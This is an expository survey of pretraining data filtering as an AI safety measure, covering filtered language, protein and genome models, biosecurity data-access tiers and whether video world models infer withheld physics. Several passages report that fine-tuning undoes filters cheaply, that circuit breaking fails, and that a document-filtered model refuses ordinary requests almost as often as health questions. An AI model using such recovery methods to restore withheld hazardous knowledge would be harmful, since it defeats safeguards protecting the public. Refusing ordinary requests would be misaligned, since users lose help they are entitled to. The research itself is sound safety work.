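Models can learn a surprising amount from text that a filter misses. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some basic French from occasional phrases in its English training documents. To test how much filtering errors matter, they randomly flipped some of their classifier's labels. Even a small increase in the error rate made the filter much less effective. They could compensate for a poor classifier by lowering its threshold and training a larger model, but this also worsened performance in the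 domain they wanted to retain.

On a test set, the blocklist in *Deep Ignorance* caught 98 percent of the documents it was meant to catch, but only 44 percent of the documents it flagged were real matches. Its terms included "bioinformatics" and "microcephaly", which appear in a great deal of harmless text. The share of false alarms in the training data was probably much higher, because relevant documents are rarer on the web than in the test set. When O'Brien and colleagues trained a further model using the classifier with a threshold of 0.5, the filter removed only 0.94 percent of the main training set. The classifier therefore scored only about one in nine of the flagged documents as more likely than not to be relevant, while the strong filter deleted all nine.

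A classifier that does well in tests can still do badly in practice. Chen and colleagues combined their chosen classifier with the Claude-based one that had scored 0.96, and the resulting filter slightly improved the model's knowledge of weapons. They suspect their test documents, which language models had written, were too unlike real web pages. They also think harm may be too subtle to capture in short instructions.

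Labelling individual tokens is difficult because a word such as "virus" can be medical in one sentence and refer to computers in the next. Nobody has a large supply of text with every word labelled, so Rathi and Radford used the internal features of another language model to label a sample. They then trained a small classifier on the sample, and it disagreed with those labels on about 11 percent of tokens. Token classifiers can still learn from rough labels. When they trained a strong classifier on a weak one's labels, the token version outperformed the weak classifier, while the document version did worse than the weak classifier. This is somewhat encouraging for video, where labelling a whole clip is much easier than labelling each moment, but it's unclear whether the result would carry over.

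More accurate classifiers wouldn't settle which dual-use material to remove. O'Brien and colleagues avoid the question by treating the WMDP-Bio papers as the definition of what is dangerous, and they acknowledge that any real boundary leaves grey areas that people can exploit. Rathi and Radford point out that their classifier finds text about medicine, which is only a proxy for text that makes a model better at medicine. A chemistry lesson might help with medicine without mentioning it. For physical knowledge, a video of someone stacking shelves might teach a model as much about how shelves collapse as a video of a collapse.

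The choice of what to remove is also political. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) points out that keyword filters can remove particular facts or historical events, and classifiers can remove whole viewpoints. Some researchers prefer not to delete anything. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026), for instance, proposes marking hazardous sentences in the training data, so that a model learns them but answers dangerous questions only when the mark is present. Another option is to give the public a filtered model and trusted users a full one, and localisation could in principle produce both from a single training run.

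Filtering can also affect how a model behaves when someone raises the missing subject. Rathi and Radford tried to teach their models to refuse health questions and answer everything else. A model trained without the medical tokens refused health questions about twice as often as an unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. A document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions. The researchers think the token-filtered model had learned to distinguish familiar text from unfamiliar text. Filtered models were much worse at telling neurology from infectious disease, both of which were unfamiliar. A robot with a similar gap might detect that a situation was unfamiliar and stop, but be unable to tell whether the hazard was fire or electricity.

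### The cost of putting the knowledge back

Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, anyone can fine-tune it on the missing material. O'Brien and colleagues tested their filtered models by training them for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed, more than in any comparable study that they found. They compared these models with ones that had undergone circuit breaking, a form of fine-tuning that scrambles a finished model's internal activity whenever a chosen subject comes up. The filtered models withstood over ten times as much further training as models with this kind of safeguard. Circuit breaking also quickly stopped working when the researchers fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia text, while the filtered models still lacked the missing knowledge after the same training. The version published at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference,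 makes the same claims.

The likely reason is that circuit breaking leaves the knowledge in the model and only interferes with its use, while a filtered model has to learn the subject from the beginning. An agent that keeps training after release will therefore probably not learn a filtered subject unless its new data cover it. This matters for robots, because their owners will want to adapt them to new tasks.

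The protection is much weaker against a determined person. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that undoing the *Deep Ignorance* filter would cost less than $100. They base this on the original paper's report that four fine-tuning runs took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. A single run of the more demanding kind would then use about 10 processor-hours, or $50 at $5 an hour. Training the model itself took about 15,600 processor-hours. Maiwald and colleagues found a similar cost, up to about $80, for their own largest filtered protein model.

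O'Brien and colleagues largely accept this point. They write that 300 million tokens is not very much in absolute terms, and that anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can almost certainly run thousands. They use "tamper-resistant" to mean much harder to undo than the alternatives. They put more hope in the data being hard to get. Creating the WMDP collections and tests cost over $200,000, and a truly dangerous collection might need scarcer expertise. The estimate of under $100 assumes someone already has suitable data. Maiwald and colleagues add that some people would lack the skill to fine-tune a model.

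Data would be scarce for only some physical hazards. Few people could assemble good data on an unusual industrial process, but anyone with a phone can film things breaking. For the more ordinary hazards, the main cost of recovering filtered knowledge might therefore be computation, which is inexpensive.

Other measurements suggest that recovery can take even less data. Glarou and Jaggi found that a document-filtered model needed between 100,000 and 130,000 tokens of medical text, roughly the length of a novel, to predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered one. The number did not rise as the models grew from 113 million to about a billion parameters. This is thousands of times less than the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two studies measured recovery differently. A model can probably get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their vocabulary and style long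 before it can answer specialist questions. An evaluation based only on prediction loss may therefore make a filter look weaker than it is.

Rathi and Radford also found that larger filtered models needed less fine-tuning to catch up, as a share of the computation used in their original training. At 1.8 billion parameters, models trained with token removal still took 13 times as long to catch up as models treated with a standard unlearning method, but models trained with document filtering took only 1.5 times as long. A larger model may fall further behind on the withheld subject and still need relatively little fine-tuning to catch up, because it learns quickly from the text it is given.

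Glarou and Jaggi tried to make recovery harder by using some of the deleted documents during training. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they made one adjustment that worsened the model's predictions of medical text. A model with about a billion parameters then needed 2.09 million tokens to recover, which is about 20 times as many as with filtering alone but only about a ten-thousandth of what it originally trained on. The method barely reduced general performance.

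Training a model on false information about the subject worked less well. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude rewrite the dangerous papers with errors, then added the false versions to the training data. This brought no convincing improvement over filtering alone, and it often raised the model's scores on the withheld subject. The researchers suspect that the model learned enough of the vocabulary to guess better. Training a world model on deliberately wrong physics may fail to protect it for a similar reason, since the wrong version may still teach it which quantities matter.

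### Information supplied in context

A filtered model can still use information that someone gives it while it is running. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude write 1,000 questions about abstracts of papers in the withheld domain. In the closed-book version, the model saw only the question. In the open-book version, it also saw the abstract, which contained the answer. The filtered models did well on the open-book version even though they had not learned the facts in training.

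Circuit breaking helped here because it disrupted the model's processing of the subject even when the answer was in the prompt. Combining it with filtering protected against more kinds of attack than either did alone, but every combination failed when the researchers first fine-tuned the model on the withheld subject and then gave it the abstract. The disruption could also cause trouble in a robot, since a model that can't process text about a hazard would presumably struggle to follow a warning label.

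O'Brien and colleagues note that when dangerous information is easy to search for, a person could find it without the model, so the model adds little. This is less reassuring for an agent that can act, because a robot might be able to carry out instructions that its user found but lacked the skill to follow. An agent also constantly receives new information from cameras, manuals and web searches. A developer would have to restrict these sources separately or monitor what the agent does with the information.

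O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could make legitimate use of the same weakness by running a filtered model on its own servers and connecting it to a database of dual-use knowledge for trusted users only. Similarly, a robot maker could give a demolition firm's machines, but not its household models, access to material on how structures fail.

### What developers have disclosed

By 2025, several leading developers said they filtered harmful content from pretraining data. O'Brien and colleagues cite documents from Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, none of which gave precise details of what the developer had removed, how much, by what method, or how it had checked that the filter worked. In February 2026, Rathi, who works at Anthropic, and Radford wrote that most frontier developers used "basic data filtering" for safety. They cited developer documents from 2024 and 2025.

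Chen and colleagues' study is unusually open for work from a frontier developer, describing the classifiers, the tests and the trade-off between harmful and harmless abilities. But it gives the models' size only as "medium", omits the share of documents the filter removed, and reports an experiment rather than the training of a released version of Claude. It also leaves fine-tuning attacks to future work. *Deep Ignorance* provides far more detail. The team released its models for others to test but withheld the filtered training data as a precaution.

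A company that builds a robot on another developer's language model often can't tell what knowledge the developer tried to keep out of it. The company could test the model for specific hazardous knowledge, but a low score on a short quiz would not show how easily the robot could learn the missing knowledge.

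## Filtering experiments with models of proteins and genomes

The closest tested case of keeping knowledge of a physical system out of a model comes from biology. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters, one for each of the 20 common types. The order of the amino acids largely determines how the chain folds and what it does in a cell. A protein language model learns from millions of these strings, often by predicting hidden letters. A genome language model learns in a similar way from DNA, which is written with four letters. Both kinds of model learn from records of the molecules themselves, unlike the language models in the previous section, which trained on text about biology.

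Models of proteins and genomes still differ from world models because they predict sequences, not the results of actions. A protein model doesn't represent time or produce rollouts, so an agent cannot practise in it. The closest equivalent to an action is a mutation. A researcher can change one letter of the sequence and compare the probabilities the model assigns to the old and new versions, which often indicates whether the altered protein would still work.

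Unlike chatbots, biological models and world models can't decline a request. A protein model takes in a string and returns probabilities, and a world model takes in a state and an action and returns the next state, whoever is asking. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) concludes that safety for biological models therefore depends mostly on outside controls, including controls on training data, model weights and access. Developers of specialised biological models also usually publish the weights, after which they no longer control who uses them. Maiwald and colleagues note that data filtering has been the preferred safeguard for these models.

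In theory, filtering should work better for models of proteins and genomes than for models of thrown balls, because biology has few laws as simple as the one that governs a throw. The US National Academies, in *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), expect AI tools for biology to keep learning patterns from large data sets. Knowledge of a virus should therefore be hard to derive from knowledge of other organisms. If filtering failed for biology, it would have little chance with household physics.

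### What ESM3-open and Evo 2 left out

ESM3-open is the smallest of EvolutionaryScale's family of protein models, and the one the company released openly. According to its *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1*, the company removed data related to viruses from the training set as a precaution before the release, along with some proteins of organisms on the US government's list of select agents and toxins. The filter also caught sequences that closely matched the listed ones. It removed about 10.6 million sequences in all, a small number compared with the 2.78 billion natural proteins the model learned from. Users can prompt the model with keywords that describe what a protein does, and the developers deleted 14 percent of these because of links to viruses or toxins.

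To measure the effect, the developers trained a second model with the same amount of computation and no filter. Both models ranked mutations by how damaging they were likely to be, and the developers compared these rankings with laboratory measurements using Spearman correlation, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship. With the filter, the correlation fell from 0.28 to 0.17 on viral proteins, but only from 0.46 to 0.45 on other proteins. A simple table of how often one amino acid replaces another in nature also scores about 0.17 on the viral proteins, so the filtered model seems to have learned almost nothing specific to them.

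The filter had much less effect on predictions of protein structure. On a scale from 0 to 1, the filtered model's predictions for viral proteins scored 0.56, against 0.60 for the unfiltered model. A plausible explanation is that viral proteins fold under the same physics as all other proteins, so a model can learn about folding from the permitted ones. The effect of a mutation on a virus depends more on facts about that virus. If so, the filter removed particular facts but left most of the general physics in place.

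*Viral Proteins Reveal Geometry of Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that ESM3-open's internal representations also separate viral proteins from the proteins of cellular organisms, even though the model was never trained on viral proteins. Related models trained on a few viral proteins separated them too. The models probably detect that these proteins differ from most of their training data, much as the token-filtered language models did with health questions.

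Evo 2 is a genome model from the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, and its partners. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues describe in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* how they trained it on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA and published the weights, code and data. They kept the genomes of viruses that infect bacteria but left out those of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. They wanted to avoid spreading the ability to design or manipulate viruses that cause disease in people. "We just wanted to be extra careful," Brian Hie, one of the team, told The New York Times (2026).

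The team found that Evo 2 predicted the withheld genomes poorly. The probabilities it gave to mutated proteins from human viruses did not correlate with how well those proteins worked in the laboratory. When testers tried to make it produce such proteins, the output was effectively random. These results are stronger than ESM3-open's but harder to interpret, because nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have done without the filter.

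Brixi and colleagues warned that further training for a particular task might get around the data exclusion. Black and colleagues confirmed in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (2025) that further training on the excluded kind of data improved Evo 2's predictions in that domain. *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, also reports that some predictive ability remains, but that it is far too weak for reliable misuse.

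The ESM3-open team excluded viruses that infect bacteria from its training data, but the Evo 2 team did not. Moritz Hanke, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins, told The New York Times that the Evo team's precaution was commendable because developers "don't get any guidance from anywhere on what they should be doing".

### The ESM-2 experiment

Neither release shows how the effect of a filter depends on its breadth or on the size of the model. Maiwald and colleagues, many of them at the UK AI Security Institute, tested both in October 2026, and also measured the cost of undoing the filter. They trained protein models from scratch at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, using the design of ESM-2, a widely used predecessor of ESM3. All the models trained on the same number of tokens, about 315 billion. The researchers defined nested groups of proteins to remove:

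- Tier 0 contains all viral proteins and their close relatives in other organisms.
- Tier 1 contains all viral proteins.
- Tier 2 contains proteins from viruses that infect eukaryotes.
- Tier 3 contains proteins from viruses that infect humans.

The researchers used two narrower tiers only for testing. Tier 0 is close to the set of data excluded from ESM3-open's training, and tier 2 is close to the set excluded from Evo 2's. At 3 billion parameters, they trained only the unfiltered model and the models with the two broadest filters.

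In the first of three tasks, the models predicted hidden letters in proteins they had not seen. Maiwald and colleagues report the loss in nats, so a model that gives the correct letter a probability of p has a loss of −ln p on that letter. The loss is ln 20, or about 3 nats, if the model gives all 20 letters equal probability, and zero if it gives the correct letter a probability of 1.

On non-viral proteins, the filtered models' loss stayed within 0.008 nats of the unfiltered models' loss at every size. An increase of 0.008 nats would lower the probability given to the correct letter from 20 percent to 19.8 percent. On viral proteins, the broadest filter raised the loss of the model with 650 million parameters by 0.161 nats, about 20 times as much, which would lower the same 20 percent to about 17. The filtered model could still guess a good deal about proteins of a kind it had never seen.

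The second task was to rank mutations, as in the ESM3-open test, using 31 sets of laboratory measurements on viral proteins and 186 on others. Removing all viral proteins lowered the average correlation on the viral sets by 0.124 at 3 billion parameters and by 0.068 at 650 million. The three smaller models showed no clear effect. Most of the drop at 3 billion parameters came from one family of viruses, the one whose sequences the unfiltered models predicted best. It was also the only family for which the researchers could be confident that the filter had lowered the correlation. The average is therefore weak evidence of how well the filter would work on any other family.

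The third task tested whether the models' internal activity could be used to predict which distant parts of a folded chain touch. At 3 billion parameters, removing all viral proteins reduced precision on viral proteins by 2.8 percentage points, while precision on other proteins rose by 0.6 points. As with ESM3-open, withholding viral sequences had fairly little effect on the model's knowledge of protein shape. Similarly, in the mutation task, the two largest models lost more performance on measurements of how well a virus thrives than on measurements of how stable its proteins are. Stability depends on physics that all proteins share, so a model can learn more about it from permitted data.

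In all three tasks, filtering tended to affect larger models more. Going from 8 million to 3 billion parameters raised the unfiltered model's correlation on viral mutations by 0.196. With all viral proteins removed from the training data, the gain was only 0.071, or 36 percent as much. On other proteins, the filtered model got 99 percent of the unfiltered model's gain. The filter made almost no difference to the smallest model, which did poorly on viral mutations anyway, so nearly all of the 0.124 gap at the largest size came from the filtered model improving less with scale. The 36 percent figure is uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 13 to 60 percent.

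The figure is still worrying for anyone relying on a filter, because a model with no viral proteins in its training data became better at predictions about viral mutations as it grew. One possible reason is that this filter left close relatives of viral proteins in the data. The broadest filter removed those too, and it increased the loss on viral proteins without noticeably hurting performance on other proteins.

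Narrow filters worked surprisingly well. The narrowest filter removed 0.11 percent of the database and the broadest removed 4.8 percent, about 42 times as much. But in models with 650 million parameters, the broadest filter raised the loss on viral proteins only 1.6 times as much as the narrowest did. For both filters, most of the increase was on proteins from human viruses, which both removed. The broader filter's advantage grew with model size, so a developer of a much larger model couldn't assume that the narrow one would be enough.

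Filtering out viral proteins did no damage elsewhere, a better result than any in the language experiments, where removing medical text also harmed performance in biology. The models seem to learn little about other proteins from viral ones. Viral proteins are also easy to find, because the database records which organism each protein came from and software can search for close relatives. A developer of a world model would probably find it harder to remove hazardous data without damaging other abilities, because hazards overlap with ordinary tasks, and harder to find that data, because video has no label for each physical process.

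### Generalising from other data and training on the missing data

Two of the findings point in opposite directions. First, when Maiwald and colleagues removed only some viral families from the training data of models with 650 million parameters, the models got worse mainly at predicting those families' sequences and stayed about as good at the rest. This suggests that a model needs data from a family to predict its sequences well, which is encouraging for a developer who wants an agent to remain ignorant of one hazard while learning about similar harmless things.

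However, training on permitted data restored some of the filtered model's performance. The researchers further trained the largest model with the broadest filter on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, which the filter would have allowed. Its average correlation on viral mutations rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63 percent of the gap to the unfiltered model's original score. But the same training also improved the unfiltered model, so the gap between them narrowed only from about 0.12 to 0.09. On a separate set of viral measurements, the filtered model closed 33 percent of its original gap.

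A developer who wants the filtered model to remain behind an unfiltered one can be fairly satisfied with these results. But harmless training moved the filtered model more than halfway to the unfiltered model's starting point, which should worry a developer who wants to keep it below a fixed level of ability, perhaps because reaching that level would make misuse practical.

Second, further training on the missing data restored the lost performance at every model size. Even at 3 billion parameters, this cost between $47 and $79 and, by a common rule of thumb, took less than half a percent of the computation used in the original training. The recovered model also improved as much as the unfiltered one when the researchers trained both on laboratory measurements, so it is unlikely to have merely picked up the style of viral sequences. Such superficial learning was a possible explanation for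 the quick recoveries in some of the language experiments.

Once the 650-million-parameter model had recovered its performance on viral proteins, its loss on other proteins was 0.011 to 0.026 nats higher. This increase was larger than the one the filter had caused, but still so small that it would hardly deter anyone from recovering that performance.

Recovery took more training in larger models. They learned more from each step of further training, but they also had more to catch up on, and the second effect was stronger. Rathi and Radford found the opposite in language models, where larger filtered models needed a smaller share of their original training to recover. It isn't clear why the two studies differ.

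Maiwald and colleagues suggest that the cost could become a serious obstacle for much larger models, but the models would have to be very large. From 650 million to 3 billion parameters, a 4.6-fold increase, the cost of restoring letter prediction rose by a factor of 3 to 6. If the cost kept growing roughly in proportion to size, restoring a protein model with 40 billion parameters would still cost only about $600 to $1,100.

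The most important limitation is that the tests measure correlations between rankings of mutations, which don't directly show what harm a person could do with the model. No benchmark yet connects the two for models of this kind. The unfiltered models were also fairly poor at ranking viral mutations, with an average correlation of only about 0.26 at the largest size, so the experiment can't show whether a filter would keep a highly capable model below a dangerous level.

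The researchers list several other reasons for caution. They trained each model only once and used a single design, so some of the differences between sizes could be due to chance. They also trained for less than a third as many steps as the original ESM-2, though the effect of filtering was still growing when they stopped and would probably have increased with longer training. They tested only one kind of recovery, and others may take less compute. A model that looks up related proteins while it is running might need no further training, just as the filtered language models could use facts supplied in their prompts.

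The price also excludes the work of finding and preparing the data. Maiwald and colleagues think this omission is reasonable for proteins, because most of the relevant sequences are already public, but it may not be for other subjects. They conclude that filtering is not a robust safeguard by itself, and that controlling access to the models or to the missing data may also be necessary.

### Controlling access to the data

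In 2026, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues proposed such a system for pathogen data in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*. They argue that controlling data may be one of the most effective ways to limit dangerous capabilities, because biological data are expensive to produce and require expertise, while computing power and code are now widely available. Some of them also wrote a companion article in *Science*, *Biological data governance in an age of AI*. Their proposal follows a call for data controls that more than 100 researchers endorsed after a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on the safety of genetic engineering.

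The proposal sorts data into five Biosecurity Data Levels according to what an AI model could learn from them. The vast majority of biological data would fall into level 0 and stay open.

| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not covered below | Open, with optional monitoring |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed, with records of who uses the data |
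| 2 | Traits that matter for outbreaks among animals | Users prove their identity |
| 3 | Traits that matter for disease in people | An authority approves the use |
| 4 | Changes that make those traits worse than in known viruses | Users undergo screening in advance |

At levels 3 and 4, researchers would work in a trusted research environment, where they would send their code to the data and receive only results that had passed a check. OpenSAFELY in England already works this way with health records. For the most hazardous data, a research team might train a model inside the environment but be unable to take the weights out. No environment of this kind has been shown to support training on the scale of a large AI model.

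Bloomfield and colleagues based the higher levels on the assumption that laboratory measurements of what a virus does are especially useful to an AI model, because it is hard to predict how a virus will behave from its genetic sequence alone. They acknowledge that several existing models predict viral fitness from sequences without such measurements. If models can generalise well enough from sequences, the levels would need revision. A related difficulty is that Maiwald and colleagues got an improvement from non-viral measurements, which would presumably be in level 0.

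The controls would apply only to new data because, as Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) points out, nobody can recall data that have reached the open web. They would therefore not have raised the $80 cost of recovery in the ESM-2 experiment, which used only public sequences. The controls would help later if the most dangerous capabilities turn out to depend on measurements that nobody has made yet. Developers might then even be able to release filtered models more freely, because people who wanted to retrain them would lack the data.

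Open science is the main source of objections. Sharing data speeds up discovery and lets other researchers check results, and Bloomfield and colleagues agree that governments should be wary of restricting it. They also note that committees at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) can take months to decide who may see human genetic data. Scientists have complained that some decisions seem arbitrary or aimed at disfavoured lines of research, and appealing them is difficult or impossible. A similar system for pathogen data could delay vaccine research as well as other work.

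To avoid this, Bloomfield and colleagues want an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the rules, with guaranteed deadlines and a right of appeal to a neutral body. The rules would bind private companies as well as scientists with government grants. They also want the rules to leave little to local judgement. They criticise existing policies for asking scientists what an experiment is "reasonably anticipated" to do, though their own definitions of the levels use the same phrase. They regard these definitions as a first draft, which the board would have to turn into lists of specific viruses, types of data and quantities.

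Outbreaks are a particularly hard case because fast sharing is most valuable when data on a dangerous virus are most sensitive. The proposal would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. This would help only if someone could lift them within days. The data released during the outbreak would also remain public after it ended.

Small laboratories might struggle to pay for secure computing, so Bloomfield and colleagues propose that Congress fund a shared platform. They also concede that the system won't work in the long run unless every country with significant biological research adopts similar rules. Secrecy also has a downside for safety. *The time window before biological AI spreads* warns that outsiders can't easily judge what a model can do if it was trained on proprietary or state-controlled data.

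Controls could apply to the models instead of the data. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) compares the data proposal with a plan from NTI, a US security organisation, to restrict access to biological AI tools according to their risk. Both approaches require a way to decide who is a legitimate user. *BioTIER* (2026), a test of whether language models refuse dangerous biology questions, recommends giving verified scientists access to some material that the public can't have. It notes that neighbouring fields have systems for verifying users through their institutions, but that nobody has yet deployed one systematically for AI biosecurity.

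## Tests of whether withheld knowledge is worked out or learned again

Removing every recording of a phenomenon may not remove the information needed to predict it, as the thrown-ball example showed. That example assumed the learner finds the right law. In tests, models often fail to find the law but still predict some kinds of missing cases well. An agent that leaves its simulator can also learn the missing knowledge by trial and error.

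### Missing speeds and missing combinations

In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) tested video models on gaps they had deliberately left in the training data. They made all the training videos with a simple two-dimensional simulator, so they knew exactly what each model had seen. In the basic tests, coloured balls moved in a straight line, collided, or fell in an arc. The model received the first three frames and generated the rest, and the researchers compared the balls' speeds in the generated video with the correct speeds.

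When the speeds and sizes were within the range of the training data, the best model's average error on straight-line motion was 0.012, close to the 0.010 found when the researchers measured the correct video in the same way. Outside that range, its error was 0.427, about 35 times as large. More training data didn't reliably help. A smaller model's error outside the range was 0.433 after training on 30,000 videos, 0.328 after 300,000 and 0.358 after 3 million.

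How well the model filled a gap in its training data depended heavily on the gap's position and size. When Kang and colleagues trained a model only on very slow and very fast balls, it made medium-speed balls speed up or slow down towards a speed in the training data, although nothing was pushing them. With a narrower gap, the model got most of the missing speeds right. In the collision test, the researchers removed whole blocks of speed combinations. The error stayed close to normal when the training data surrounded the missing block, but it was large beyond the outer edge of the data.

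Suppose a developer doesn't want a model to know how far a shelf sags under a heavy load. Removing only the videos of shelves that carry 30 to 35 kilograms would probably achieve little, because the model could estimate the sag from lighter and heavier loads. Removing all videos of loads above 30 kilograms should work better. This is somewhat encouraging because many hazards involve extreme speeds, temperatures or forces, though others involve dangerous combinations of ordinary quantities.

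Outside the range, the models seemed to copy the most similar training example instead of applying a rule. After training on fast balls that moved in both directions, a model sometimes made a slow ball turn round halfway through the video. Models matched examples by colour first, then by size, speed and shape. When the colours were swapped, a model trained on balls of one colour and squares of another turned the balls into squares and the squares into balls in all 1,400 tests. A gap in the training data may therefore lead a model to produce a clear video of the wrong outcome. This would hide the withheld fact, but an agent practising in the simulator would learn something false and get no warning.

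New combinations of familiar objects were much easier for the models. In these tests, each scene contained a red ball and four objects from a set of eight types, such as jars, bars and sticks, which fell and hit one another. Kang and colleagues kept ten of the 70 possible combinations of four types out of training, and people judged whether the generated videos looked physically plausible.

| Model parameters | Combinations in training | Implausible videos, familiar combinations | Implausible videos, new combinations |
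|---|---|---|---|
| 456 million | 6 | 3% | 67% |
| 456 million | 30 | 3% | 18% |
| 456 million | 60 | 2% | 10% |
| 90 million | 60 | 3% | 24% |

The six combinations in the smallest training set already included every pair of object types, so seeing each pair interact wasn't enough. After training on 60 combinations and ten times as many videos, the larger model produced plausible videos of new combinations nine times out of ten. Deleting one dangerous combination from a varied data set would therefore probably not stop a model from predicting roughly what happens, and a larger model would predict it better. But a plausible video can still show the wrong outcome, so these figures may overstate how well the models predicted outcomes.

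Models also combined separately learned events into a sequence. One model was trained on videos of two balls colliding and separate videos of a ball bouncing off a wall. It correctly predicted a collision near a wall followed by a bounce, a sequence that was not in its training data. This is a short, harmless example of the earlier worry that a model could assemble a hazard from permitted steps.

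The model did worse when small details mattered. It often got wrong whether a ball would pass through a gap of almost exactly its own width, where a difference of about a pixel decided the outcome. Kang and colleagues concluded that images alone may not carry enough information to model physics precisely. If so, an agent trained only on video might learn roughly what a mechanism does, but not the tolerances needed to make it fail in a particular way.

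### Accurate orbits and wrong forces

A model can make excellent predictions without finding the law behind them. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions in new solar systems with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. The researchers then checked whether the model had learned Newton's law of gravitation,

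F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

where F is the force between a planet and its sun, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, and r is the distance between them. They fine-tuned the model to predict forces and used a program to search for the formula that best fitted its answers. On five different samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas, all of them wrong. In one of them, F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), distance has no effect on gravity at all. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to the correct law every time.

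The models in this study seemed to retain mainly what their original task required. Vafa and colleagues also trained models on records of the board game Othello and then fine-tuned them to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed boards often contained errors but frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real ones. A world model that learned only to predict the next frame may similarly lack quantities needed for a different purpose, which would offer some protection even without a filter.

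However, the failure with gravity came largely from the model's design. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, got a generic transformer to represent forces by making three changes:

- They fed in positions as continuous numbers. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and a transformer has to learn from scratch which bins are next to each other.
- They added noise to the positions the model saw during training, so that small errors no longer built up from one prediction to the next.
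- They let the model see only the last few positions, not the planet's whole history.

The third change works because the next position of a planet depends only on the present one and the one before:

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²

Here r is position, Δt is a short time step and a is the acceleration due to gravity. A model with a long history can fit an ellipse to the past orbit and continue the curve, as Kepler did. A model with a short history has too little of the curve to do this, and Liu and colleagues found that it represented forces instead. On a simpler task, improving the design by halving the number of bins reduced the error in the model's internal map of positions by a factor of about 2.5, compared with about 2.2 for doubling the data.

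These orbits are idealised, with one planet and a fixed sun, and a law is much harder to find in ordinary video. But the design changes aren't specific to gravity. An earlier project also recovered Newton's law of gravitation from orbits, but only by building his laws of motion into the network. If general design improvements can turn a model that only fits curves into one that uses forces, a developer who finds that one architecture fails to work out withheld knowledge can't assume that the next will fail too.

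### Experiments with real objects

In *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025) introduced Physics-IQ, which tests video models against films of 66 real experiments on solid objects, fluids, heat, light and magnetism. A model receives the start of a film, such as a tennis ball rolling towards a rubber duck, and generates the next five seconds. Its score depends on how closely the location, timing and amount of movement match the real film. They concluded that a model may be able to learn certain physical principles from observation alone, but that significant challenges remain.

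A low score on such a test doesn't prove that a model lacks the knowledge. Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-IQ Verified*, found that 69 of the benchmark's 198 test videos came with unclear descriptions. Some omitted necessary information, such as a ball's speed, and others were wrong. Clearer descriptions raised the scores of five of the six models tested, while removing irrelevant movement from the reference videos lowered the scores of all six. These corrections and a new scoring method moved the top model down to third place. A developer who used a benchmark like the original to confirm that a filter had worked might have taken a low score caused by unclear descriptions as evidence that the model lacked the knowledge.

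Physics-IQ also can't show whether a model worked something out, because it doesn't control what the model saw in training. A model that correctly predicts how a row of dominoes falls may have been trained on thousands of similar videos. The survey *World Models* (2026) concludes that current video models capture regularities that correlate with physical behaviour, but don't treat physical laws as hard constraints. It leaves open whether training on video can ever be enough, or whether a model has to act in the world and observe the results.

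### An agent trained on recordings

Dreamer 4, the Minecraft agent from the first section, transferred most of what it had learned about actions to two regions that it had seen only in video without action labels. To test how many labels the world model needs, Hafner and colleagues trained it on all the video but included the players' key presses and mouse movements for only part of it. With 100 labelled hours, about 4 percent of the total, the model achieved 85 percent of the benefit of full labelling on one measure of image accuracy and all of it on another. With 10 hours, it achieved 53 percent on the first measure and 75 percent on the second.

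These scores cover only the next 16 frames, or 0.8 seconds of play. A model could do well on them by predicting how the view changes as the player walks and turns, and still be wrong about what lava does to the player. The result is good evidence that knowledge of basic controls transfers to unfamiliar places, but much weaker evidence about hazards that exist only in those places.

Hafner and colleagues' training method also kept the agent close to its recordings by starting every imagined rollout from a recorded situation and penalizing the agent for straying too far from the behaviour it had first learned by imitating players. Practice in the simulator still made it better than agents that only imitated, with the largest gains on the hardest items. But the method discourages exploration that might uncover something missing from the data. An agent without the penalty might find more, though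 it would also be more likely to exploit errors in the simulator.

### Hints scattered through text

Language models can sometimes infer a fact that no training document contains. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on distances between real cities and five places with names such as "City 50337". City 50337 was Paris, but this appeared nowhere in the fine-tuning data. Each distance puts the place on a circle around a known city, and a few circles cross at a single point. The researchers used only cities at least 2,000 kilometres away, so that no nearby city would reveal the answer, and added noise so that the model couldn't just match memorised distances.

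When asked what each place was, the fine-tuned models named the right city 56 percent of the time on average. The distances were not in the prompt, and the models wrote out no reasoning before answering, so they had probably combined the hints during fine-tuning. They could also use the result to answer questions about typical food, giving the right answer an average probability of 57 percent when the wrong options were dishes from neighbouring countries.

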